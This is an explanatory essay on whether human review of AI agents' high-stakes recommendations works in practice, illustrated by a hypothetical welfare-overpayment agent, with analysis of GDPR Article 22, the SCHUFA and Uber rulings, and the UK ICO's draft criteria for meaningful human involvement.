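# Human Review of High-Stakes Decisions Recommended by AI Agents

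## What human review of automated recommendations is meant to do

In human review of automated recommendations, a person examines what a computer system proposes before, or sometimes shortly after, an organisation acts on it. Banks use it when software scores loan applications, hospitals when software reads scans, and public agencies when software checks who qualifies for a benefit. Many laws require it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made by machines alone, and the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found 41 official documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight, from places as far apart as Canada and Kenya.

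Most of these rules were developed for software that sorts or scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the standard models of human oversight all assume that a person receives a classifier's output. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through several steps, choosing its own plan and using tools such as databases, code and messages. Before a person sees anything, the agent may have gathered the evidence, decided several smaller questions and written up the case for a conclusion. It is far from obvious whether a human check at that point still protects anyone.

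### Recommendations, decisions and reviewers

A recommendation is an output that proposes a decision, which a person or organisation then adopts, changes or rejects. The decision is high-stakes when it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as when a lender refuses credit or an agency stops a benefit. A human-review requirement is a rule that a person, the reviewer, must examine the recommendation.

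Such rules offer the reassurance that "AI decides nothing on its own," as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, is wary of this reassurance. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a system that only recommends has still selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them before the reviewer gets involved. If the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is still effectively automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

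*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two reviewer roles by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If no decision can be made without the reviewer, the reviewer is a gate, usually called "in the loop". If the system makes decisions by default and the reviewer can only stop or change them, the reviewer is a switch, or "on the loop". An influential scale of automation levels puts the two roles on adjacent steps. At one step the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes in time. The difference matters a good deal to the people affected by the decisions. If the reviewer is ill for a week, every case is delayed when the reviewer is a gate, but every case goes through when the reviewer is a switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a third role, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and monitors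 aggregate performance. That person can cover a great many cases but learns late of harm in any one of them.

None of these positions guarantees that oversight happens. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but they reserve "overseer" for someone with the preparation and the means to notice trouble and step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measures its effectiveness by how much rarer or milder it makes harm. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case can satisfy a formal requirement without reducing any harm.

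### A welfare case

A welfare agency might use an AI agent to look for overpayments. The agent compares a claimant's wage records with the income the claimant reported and finds a gap. It writes to the claimant for an explanation, waits, and gets no answer. It then calculates the overpayment and drafts a memo that recommends stopping payments and gives reasons. The memo and its supporting evidence make up the case file, which a caseworker reads before approving or rejecting the recommendation.

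Payments continue until the caseworker approves, so the caseworker is a gate, but only for the last step. Baum and Laux note that one person can be a gate for one part of a process and a switch for another, as with a car that asks before changing lanes but picks its own route. In the welfare case, nobody approved the choice of records, the wording of the letter, the address it went to, or the number of days the agent waited before treating silence as an answer, though any of these could determine the outcome.

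The example is hypothetical, but parts of it are already in place. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI technology that analyses cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program and flags potential problems. The programme provides federal food assistance to roughly 36 million Americans. Its payment error rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. Most states with a rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to look for errors. The agent in the example not only flags problems but also contacts the claimant and drafts the decision.

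Suppose the agency had bought a risk score instead. The caseworker would see one number, say an 80 percent chance of an overpayment, and would still have to open the records, write the letter and do the sums. The reviewer would have to decide how much weight to give that number. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who considers a reoffending score alongside their own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. They contrast this with arrangements in which a person reasons by means of the system and could not have formed the same judgment without it. A caseworker who knows a claimant only through the agent's memo is partway to that second kind of arrangement. But a memo also offers more to check than a number alone, because the caseworker can look up the wage record or redo the calculation.

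### Four purposes

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require human involvement rarely say what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, some of them modest or cynical, such as slowing the system down, preserving someone's job, or showing that someone took action. Arguments about high-stakes decisions rely mainly on four purposes: correcting errors, weighing individual circumstances, respecting the person affected, and keeping someone accountable.

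The simplest purpose of human review is to correct errors. For example, a caseworker might notice that the agent matched the wrong person's wages or spread a summer's earnings over the whole year. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. A caseworker with a catch rate of 50 percent removes 5 of those errors. If the same caseworker also rejects 10 percent of the 90 correct recommendations, that adds 9 new errors, and the agency ends up with 14 wrong decisions instead of the 10 it would have had without review.

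More generally, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, a condition that gets harder to meet as the agent improves. Counting all errors equally can mislead, though, because cutting off someone who qualifies may do far more damage than paying someone else for a month too long.

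Agencies will find the approval rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers accept, easier to record, but it is hard to interpret. Green describes official guidance that treats near-constant agreement as a sign that the machine is really deciding alone. But the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in production. Both positions are reasonable, and an approval rate of 98 percent fits an excellent agent and an inattentive reviewer equally well.

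A recommendation that is correct according to the records can also be wrong for the person it affects. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. In the welfare case, the claimant may have been in hospital when the letter arrived. To weigh such circumstances, the caseworker needs discretion and a source of information outside the case file. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the more a reviewer tailors decisions to individuals, the less the agency can promise to treat similar cases alike.

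Another reason for human review is respect for the person affected, which does not depend on accuracy. In the stronger version of this argument, a machine's decision reduces someone to their data, and a human's involvement is respectful in itself. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human has to do something for the person, such as consider their situation or give them a chance to contest the decision. The weaker version seems better, because a caseworker who approved every memo unread would satisfy the stronger one, even though it is hard to see how the claimant would benefit.

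Finally, review can keep someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues accept that an organisation may fairly hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and those who designed, bought or deployed it.

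A review can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A caseworker who signs forty memos an hour gives the claimant a named official to complain about, but has no time to check a wage record. Auditors who sample closed cases each month may discover that the agent keeps misreading one employer's payroll data, a pattern no single caseworker would notice, but they do not give any claimant a hearing. The purpose also determines who should review. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that a reviewer checking accuracy should know the subject matter, one checking legal compliance should know the rules, and one responsible for transparency should understand how the AI system works. To review for fairness, the organisation first has to define fairness and decide how to measure it.

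### The best case for review, and Green's case against relying on it

Some of the most striking evidence for human review comes from Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which tried to detect fraud without it, using a system called MIDAS. Crootof and colleagues recount that MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. An audit later found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

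That is a large difference, but it did not come from an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from those that did not. A process that gets 44 percent of its fraud accusations wrong is also still terrible. But MIDAS does show how much harm a system can do when nobody checks its output before it affects someone's wages.

The EDPS gives most weight to review before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm at that stage, whereas an appeal comes after the payments have stopped. Green, a critic of review policies, adds that rights to request human intervention afterwards put the burden on people whom the decision has already hurt and who may lack the means or knowledge to use those rights. The best one could hope for is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which reviewers step in when the system is wrong, leave it alone when it is right,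 and human and machine together do better than either would alone. All of this depends on funding for reviewers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

Green objects that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. Of the 41 documents in the survey, 20 restrict decisions by "solely" automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 ask for human input that is "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches fail because, as the great majority of studies suggest, people cannot reliably perform the oversight asked of them. They show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, and when they do override a system, they often do so in the wrong cases.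 Green attributes part of the problem to agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, then asking the same staff to check the predictions. However, Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green also argues that if review does not work, requiring it makes flawed tools seem legitimate and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a reoffending score, when sentencing, on condition that they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. In Detroit,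 police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and disciplined the officers, although by the chief's own admission the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green proposes that agencies publicly justify an algorithm, with evidence, before adopting it.

The political charge depends heavily on the empirical one. If reviewers did catch most wrong recommendations, the public's sense of security would be largely deserved, although Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a tool that is unjust when it works as intended. The empirical claim is therefore the one to test first, and Green's evidence does not settle it for AI agents. That evidence comes mostly from risk scores, face matches and similar predictions, and none of it involves a system that investigates a case and writes a memo. Green also leaves open how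 far better design could improve oversight.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, examine how organisations describe human review. By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" for talk of a "human in the loop" that presents a system as favourably as possible and leaves out the awkward facts. They argue that "human in the loop" suited the remote-controlled machines that engineers once drew, because those had an actual loop, with information flowing from sensors to a controller and instructions flowing back. A system that produces decisions about people has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't reveal what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether it makes any difference when they do. The welfare agency could truthfully announce that a caseworker reviews every case whether the caseworker checks the wage records or only clicks "approve". Wilson and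 colleagues suggest asking anyone who makes such a claim what effect the human has on the decisions, and what evidence there is of it. The agency could not answer from its approval rate, because it would need to know how many of the agent's wrong memos its caseworkers had stopped and how many sound ones they had turned down.

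## When a reviewer takes a decision outside European rules on automated decisions

Under EU data-protection law, what a caseworker does with a memo can change the claimant's rights as well as the outcome of the case. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, but it stops applying once a person is involved enough. An agency that has a caseworker review its AI agent's recommendations may therefore be adding a safeguard or removing the claimant's protection under Article 22.

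### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

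The Court held that the rule applies only when three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes a "measure" in its meaning and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like someone's health, finances or performance at work. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit clearly does.

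A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it fits an exception. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A welfare agency would normally need an authorising law, because it has no contract with claimants and their consent is hardly free if they might lose the benefit by refusing. An agent that assessed disability claims would also face the stricter limits on sensitive data such as health records.

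Even then, the person keeps some minimum rights. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article mentions only "suitable measures", but the Court of Justice held, relying on recital 71, that these must include the same rights. This human intervention is a remedy after an automated decision, and its legal effect differs from that of a caseworker approving a memo beforehand.

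Suppose one EU welfare agency lets its agent stop payments by itself, under a national law that permits this. The claimant can demand that a person look at the case, and can ask the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second agency has a caseworker approve each memo. If the caseworker's involvement is sufficient, Article 22 doesn't apply, the agency needs no special law, and the claimant loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The claimant may also lose the right to information about the logic. The GDPR grants that right "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves room to argue that it applies more widely, but the Court described it as one of the extra rights that come with automated decision-making.

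The second claimant still has some protection. The agency must keep personal data accurate, have a lawful ground for using them and be able to show that it complies. National law may allow an appeal, and the EU's AI Act separately requires oversight of high-risk systems. The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Losing the other rights might be fair if the caseworker checks the wage records and listens to the claimant, but it is very unfair if the caseworker just clicks "approve".

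European regulators have tried to prevent that outcome. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has consistently required meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A decision that a reviewer merely rubber-stamps therefore still counts in law as solely automated. The difficulty is that the agency will say a caseworker decided, and someone has to show that this isn't true.

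### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

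OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, given that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice answered yes. It held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include calculating a score. It regarded the score as solely automated because SCHUFA's activity was profiling. It considered the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

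The Court held that the decision was made when the software produced the score, before any bank employee was involved. It therefore didn't have to decide whether the employee's role was meaningful or how much human involvement is enough. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, this means the credit reference agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22.

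The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could say it had made none and so owed OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. Its judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

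### Symbolic reviewers at Uber, and explanations in Austria

The question left unanswered in SCHUFA had come up eight months earlier, in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated because members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

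The appeal court concluded that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers in person. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain automated decisions that relied on drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles.

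The Uber ruling may be the more useful precedent for the welfare agency, because Uber ran the software and employed the reviewers, as the agency does, whereas SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations. The Dutch judges looked at what the reviewers could contribute and expected Uber to prove it. The agency would need more evidence of this than a caseworker's name at the bottom of a memo. The ruling is national, so courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow it.

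In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a poor automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be acceptable. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the customer's interests against the company's.

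The ruling could be very useful to a claimant whose case the welfare agent handled. The agency might have to tell her that the agent spread her summer earnings over the whole year, and that she would have kept her benefit if it had assigned them to the months when she earned them. She could then dispute that specific mistake. A memo that said only that her reported income was "inconsistent with employer records" would not tell her what the mistake was. But the ruling concerned the right to information about automated decisions, so the agency would probably reply that the right doesn't apply because a caseworker made this one.

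### Which of the agent's steps is the decision?

A credit score is a single output, whereas the welfare agent selects a claimant, compares records, sends a letter, waits, calculates a debt and writes a memo, all before the caseworker sees anything. Article 22 could apply to any of these steps that meets the three conditions by itself. It is easy to tell whether each step was automated, but harder to decide whether it counts as a decision with a significant effect.

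The argument that the European rules apply is weakest for selecting the claimant for a check. Being selected is unpleasant, but the claimant may never hear of a check that finds nothing. The argument is stronger if selection itself has consequences, for example if the agency delays payments to everyone under investigation. If the AI agent suspended payments while it waited for a reply, the rules would clearly cover the suspension, because the money would stop before any caseworker opened the file.

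The letter and the deadline are harder to classify. If the agent treats silence as confirmation of an overpayment, a claimant who is in hospital for three weeks loses the case because the deadline was fourteen days instead of thirty, even though choosing a deadline looks like administration. A court could see the deadline as part of the process behind the final decision, which seems more natural than calling it a separate decision. The claimant would then challenge the memo and use the right to an explanation to find out about the deadline.

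The debt calculation is much closer to SCHUFA's score. The agent produces a figure from personal data, and the agency may demand exactly that amount. If the caseworker thinks carefully about whether to stop the benefit but copies the agent's figure of €1,840 without checking it, stopping the benefit would be a human decision, but the amount would arguably still be an automated one. Article 22 doesn't require a court to treat everything in a memo as a single decision, and carefully reviewing one part shouldn't excuse a caseworker from reviewing another.

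The memo's recommendation to stop payments is the best candidate overall. The caseworker acts on it, so it plays the same role as the score in SCHUFA, and it reflects all the earlier choices. The agency could reply that a memo, unlike a score, comes with evidence the caseworker can check, but the existence of the file doesn't prove that the caseworker checks it.

### Cases that no reviewer sees

Human review also cannot help people whose cases the agent never passes on. Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications, and its agent sends 20 to a recruiter and rejects the other 380. Article 22 protects each individual, so however carefully the recruiter reviews the 20, the other 380 applicants were still rejected without any human involvement. Recital 71 mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

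In the welfare case, the people in this position may not know that anything happened. The agent might compare a claimant's records, find no overpayment and close the file, which most claimants would welcome. But if the same records showed that the agency had been paying the claimant too little, and the agent missed it or had no instruction to look for it, the claimant would keep losing money every month and the caseworker would never receive a memo to correct.

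Article 22 covers some of these cases more clearly than others. If the claimant had asked for a higher payment and the agent had turned the request down, that would be an automatic refusal, much like the refusal of an online credit application. A decision is harder to identify if the claimant had asked for nothing, because a court might say that the claimant's position hadn't changed. The claimant would also have no letter to show a lawyer. The harm could be the same in both cases, but the legal protection is far less certain in the second.

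An agency that wants to rely on human review therefore has to account for every route a case can take, including rejections, closures and requests that the agent never forwards. For each route that significantly affects someone without a caseworker's involvement, the agency needs an exception under Article 22 and the accompanying safeguards, even if caseworkers carefully review the memos they do receive.

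### Does "draws strongly" cover the memo?

There is a good argument that SCHUFA already covers recommendations by AI agents. If a credit score can be a decision because the bank nearly always follows it, a memo recommending a specific outcome, with reasons, should qualify even more easily when caseworkers nearly always follow it. The Court of Justice chose a broad concept of decision so that organisations couldn't escape the rules by calling the automated part preparatory. Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024) reported in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that European authorities had already indicated that the judgment might apply outside financial services.

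The welfare agency could reply that the Court was concerned with three parties: a person, a scoring company and a lender. When one agency both runs the agent and employs the caseworker, it holds all the information and cannot send the claimant back and forth between two organisations. This distinction is fair, but the claimant could still use the Uber reasoning to argue that the caseworker's involvement was symbolic. If the agency won on that point too, the claimant would lose the explanation, which is the kind of result the Court wanted to avoid.

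A more serious objection is that the Court didn't say how to measure "draws strongly". It also wrote of a score that plays a "determining role" and relied on a finding about "almost all cases", but it gave no percentage and no method for calculating one. The choice of method matters because two agencies with the same overall approval rate can differ in how often they reject a particular kind of recommendation. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos at each of two agencies, where 900 recommend closing the case and 100 recommend stopping payments. Caseworkers at the first agency accept all 900 closures but only 60 of the stops. Caseworkers at the second accept all 100 stops but reopen 40 of the closures. Both agencies have an approval rate of 96 percent, yet a claimant whose payments the agent recommends stopping has a 40 percent chance of a different result at the first agency and none at the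 second.

SCHUFA points towards the narrower figure, because the Wiesbaden court had looked at what happened after an insufficient score. For the welfare agency, that is the share of recommendations to stop payments that are followed. This approval rate still measures agreement, whereas "draws strongly" refers to reliance. Near-constant agreement is a decent sign of reliance when a bank employee has little to examine besides a credit score, but a weaker one when the reviewer has a case file full of evidence.

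Other evidence could show whether caseworkers rely on the memos. A court could ask how long they spend on a file, whether they open the underlying records, and whether they ever contact a claimant. DLA Piper warns that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. An agency makes it easier to rely on the memos if it requires a page of reasons to reject a recommendation but only a click to approve one, so a claimant's lawyer should want to know about such a requirement.

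The claimant, however, has almost none of this evidence, because she knows only about her own case. The agency has the logs and the approval figures, and her special right to information about the automated process applies only if she can show that the decision was automated. OQ didn't have to solve this problem at the Court of Justice. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges took the banks' reliance on the score from the referring court's description, so whether the score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding. A claimant whose national court is less convinced would have a much weaker case. OQ's complaint, which the Hesse commissioner had rejected, took more than five years to produce the ruling.

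This objection is strong but not decisive. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles, and the Amsterdam judges held Uber's lack of evidence against the company. Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without anyone invoking it, so a data-protection authority can also investigate an agency on its own initiative and demand the records that a claimant cannot get. If courts and authorities consistently made the agency prove what its caseworkers do, the claimant's ignorance would matter much less.

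On balance, not every recommendation by an agent is an automated decision under SCHUFA. A claimant has a good case if caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation to stop payments and the agency cannot show that they check anything, but a poor one if they regularly go back to the evidence and sometimes change the result. Many agencies will fall between the two. The law is uncertain for them, so a cautious agency should explain its decisions and let claimants contest them even if it believes Article 22 does not apply.

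### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would describe solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seemed to share some of this concern. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

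A later Council draft from June 2026 kept a smaller change. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) begins with the existing right and then clarifies when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, customers can argue that automation isn't necessary when an employee could do the job, but they would lose that argument under the new wording. Some companies might then drop human review before the decision and offer it only to customers who ask for it afterwards. The change would matter most to lenders and other businesses, while a welfare agency that relies on an authorising law would gain nothing from it.

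The Council did not adopt the June draft then. The item came off the agenda after a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (the Czech association AAVIT, 2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The June recital is therefore a guide to the Council's thinking, but may not be the agreed wording.

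Negotiations between the institutions can start only once Parliament has adopted its position. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 remains in force. The June recital would also leave "solely" undefined, so agencies would still have to look to the courts and the data-protection authorities to learn how much their caseworkers must do to take a decision outside the article.

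## What a reviewer must do under British and North American rules

The GDPR does not define "solely", so a European agency has to use court rulings and regulators' guidance to work out how much its caseworkers must do. Lawmakers and regulators in Britain and North America have mostly tried to state this explicitly. Their rules differ on whether a recommendation to a human triggers them at all, and on what the human then has to do.

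In the UK and under California's privacy regulations, as in the EU, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a human reviewer does enough. Colorado and the Canadian federal government regulate systems that recommend decisions, even if a person makes the final decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do under the UK and California rules, but much less reason under the Colorado and Canadian federal rules.

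### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which the UK had kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The new articles are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old Article 22 still applies if an agency stopped someone's benefit in January 2026.

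Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU regulators reach much the same standard by interpretation, but Britain has now written it into statute. Anyone applying the British test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

The bigger change is to decisions that fail the test, which used to be unlawful unless an exception applied. Now an organisation may generally automate them if Article 22C's safeguards are in place. It must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026).

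A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health records. An organisation may automate a significant decision based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A decision about a disability benefit would usually fall under this rule, but a check of wage records usually would not.

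This makes it easier for the welfare agency to admit that its agent decides. An EU agency that does so needs a national law authorising the automation. A British agency still needs legal power to stop the benefit and a lawful ground for using the data, but for ordinary wage data it can let the agent decide if it offers the four safeguards. One argument for this approach is that agencies will have less reason to pretend that a caseworker is in control. The drawback is that a human may not look at a claimant's case until after the money has stopped, the arrangement that did so much damage in Michigan.

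Article 22D also lets a minister declare by regulations, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in a particular kind of case is or isn't meaningful. A minister could use this power to settle whether approving an AI agent's memo is enough.

For the intelligence services, the same Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A caseworker who approved every memo unread would pass that test. The ordinary test, which requires "meaningful" human involvement, is clearly meant to be harder to pass, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful" and leaves the ICO to do so.

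### The ICO's draft criteria

According to the ICO's interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, published on 31 March 2026, a reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and must consider the data and factors behind the decision.

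These criteria apply every time, to every person. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because if a caseworker reads only one memo in ten, the agency has automated the other nine decisions. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The review must also come before the agency applies the decision to the claimant, and the agency should record what the reviewer did.

The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful. This case is fairly easy because the manager can read the whole record in a minute and probably knows the employee. A caseworker reading a memo about a stranger's wages is further from the evidence, and the agent chose which evidence to put in the memo.

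The criteria fit AI agents least well on this point. The reviewer must consider the data on which the decision "was based", which in practice means the data the agent used. A caseworker could check every document in the file, satisfy this criterion and still stop the payments of the claimant who was in hospital when the letter came. The ICO's list is not exhaustive, so a court could require more, but the draft doesn't tell a caseworker to look for what the agent left out.

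The draft is more helpful on the agent's smaller choices. The ICO treats a conclusion reached through analysis as a decision if it may influence actions or engage someone's rights. It excludes the mechanical application of a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's refusal of certain payment cards. If a manager fixed a fourteen-day deadline for all claimants, an agent that enforces it is probably applying a rule. If the agent chose fourteen days for one claimant after analysing her record, that choice looks much more like a decision in its own right, though Article 22A would still cover it only if it had a significant effect.

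All of this is provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the March text as a draft, and the older guidance remains available until the new version is final. An agency can treat the criteria as a good indication of what the regulator will expect, but they don't bind a court.

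### Employers who thought they had a human in charge

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) also looks at how organisations apply the test, drawing on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers used software to score CVs and written answers, run behavioural games and psychometric tests, and assess video interviews.

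Most of these employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They pointed out that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who advanced to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

In one case study, the tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated because the manager didn't review them, despite clicking the button and having the access, authority and training to do so.

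The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles. If all the applicants took its assessment, reading each result for three minutes would take one person 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. The company bought the tool to avoid that work. The ICO accepts that there is a tension here, most noticeably in rejections, but it doesn't relax the rule. An employer must either review every candidate properly or admit that it is automating the decision and provide the safeguards.

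Most employers had done neither, because an employer that thinks a human is deciding sees no need for safeguards against automation. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good starting point. But a rejected candidate who doesn't know that software made the decision will struggle to contest it.

The evidence is limited because the ICO didn't audit anyone, didn't examine outcomes for candidates, and writes of "most" employers without giving a count. The thirty-odd volunteers are also not a representative sample. Employers willing to discuss their hiring software with a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the sample may well understate the problem.

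The findings also cast doubt on the surveys. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement and their owners call them "decision support". In other government research, 84 percent of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, but the employers in the recruitment report would presumably have said the same.

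### California's way out

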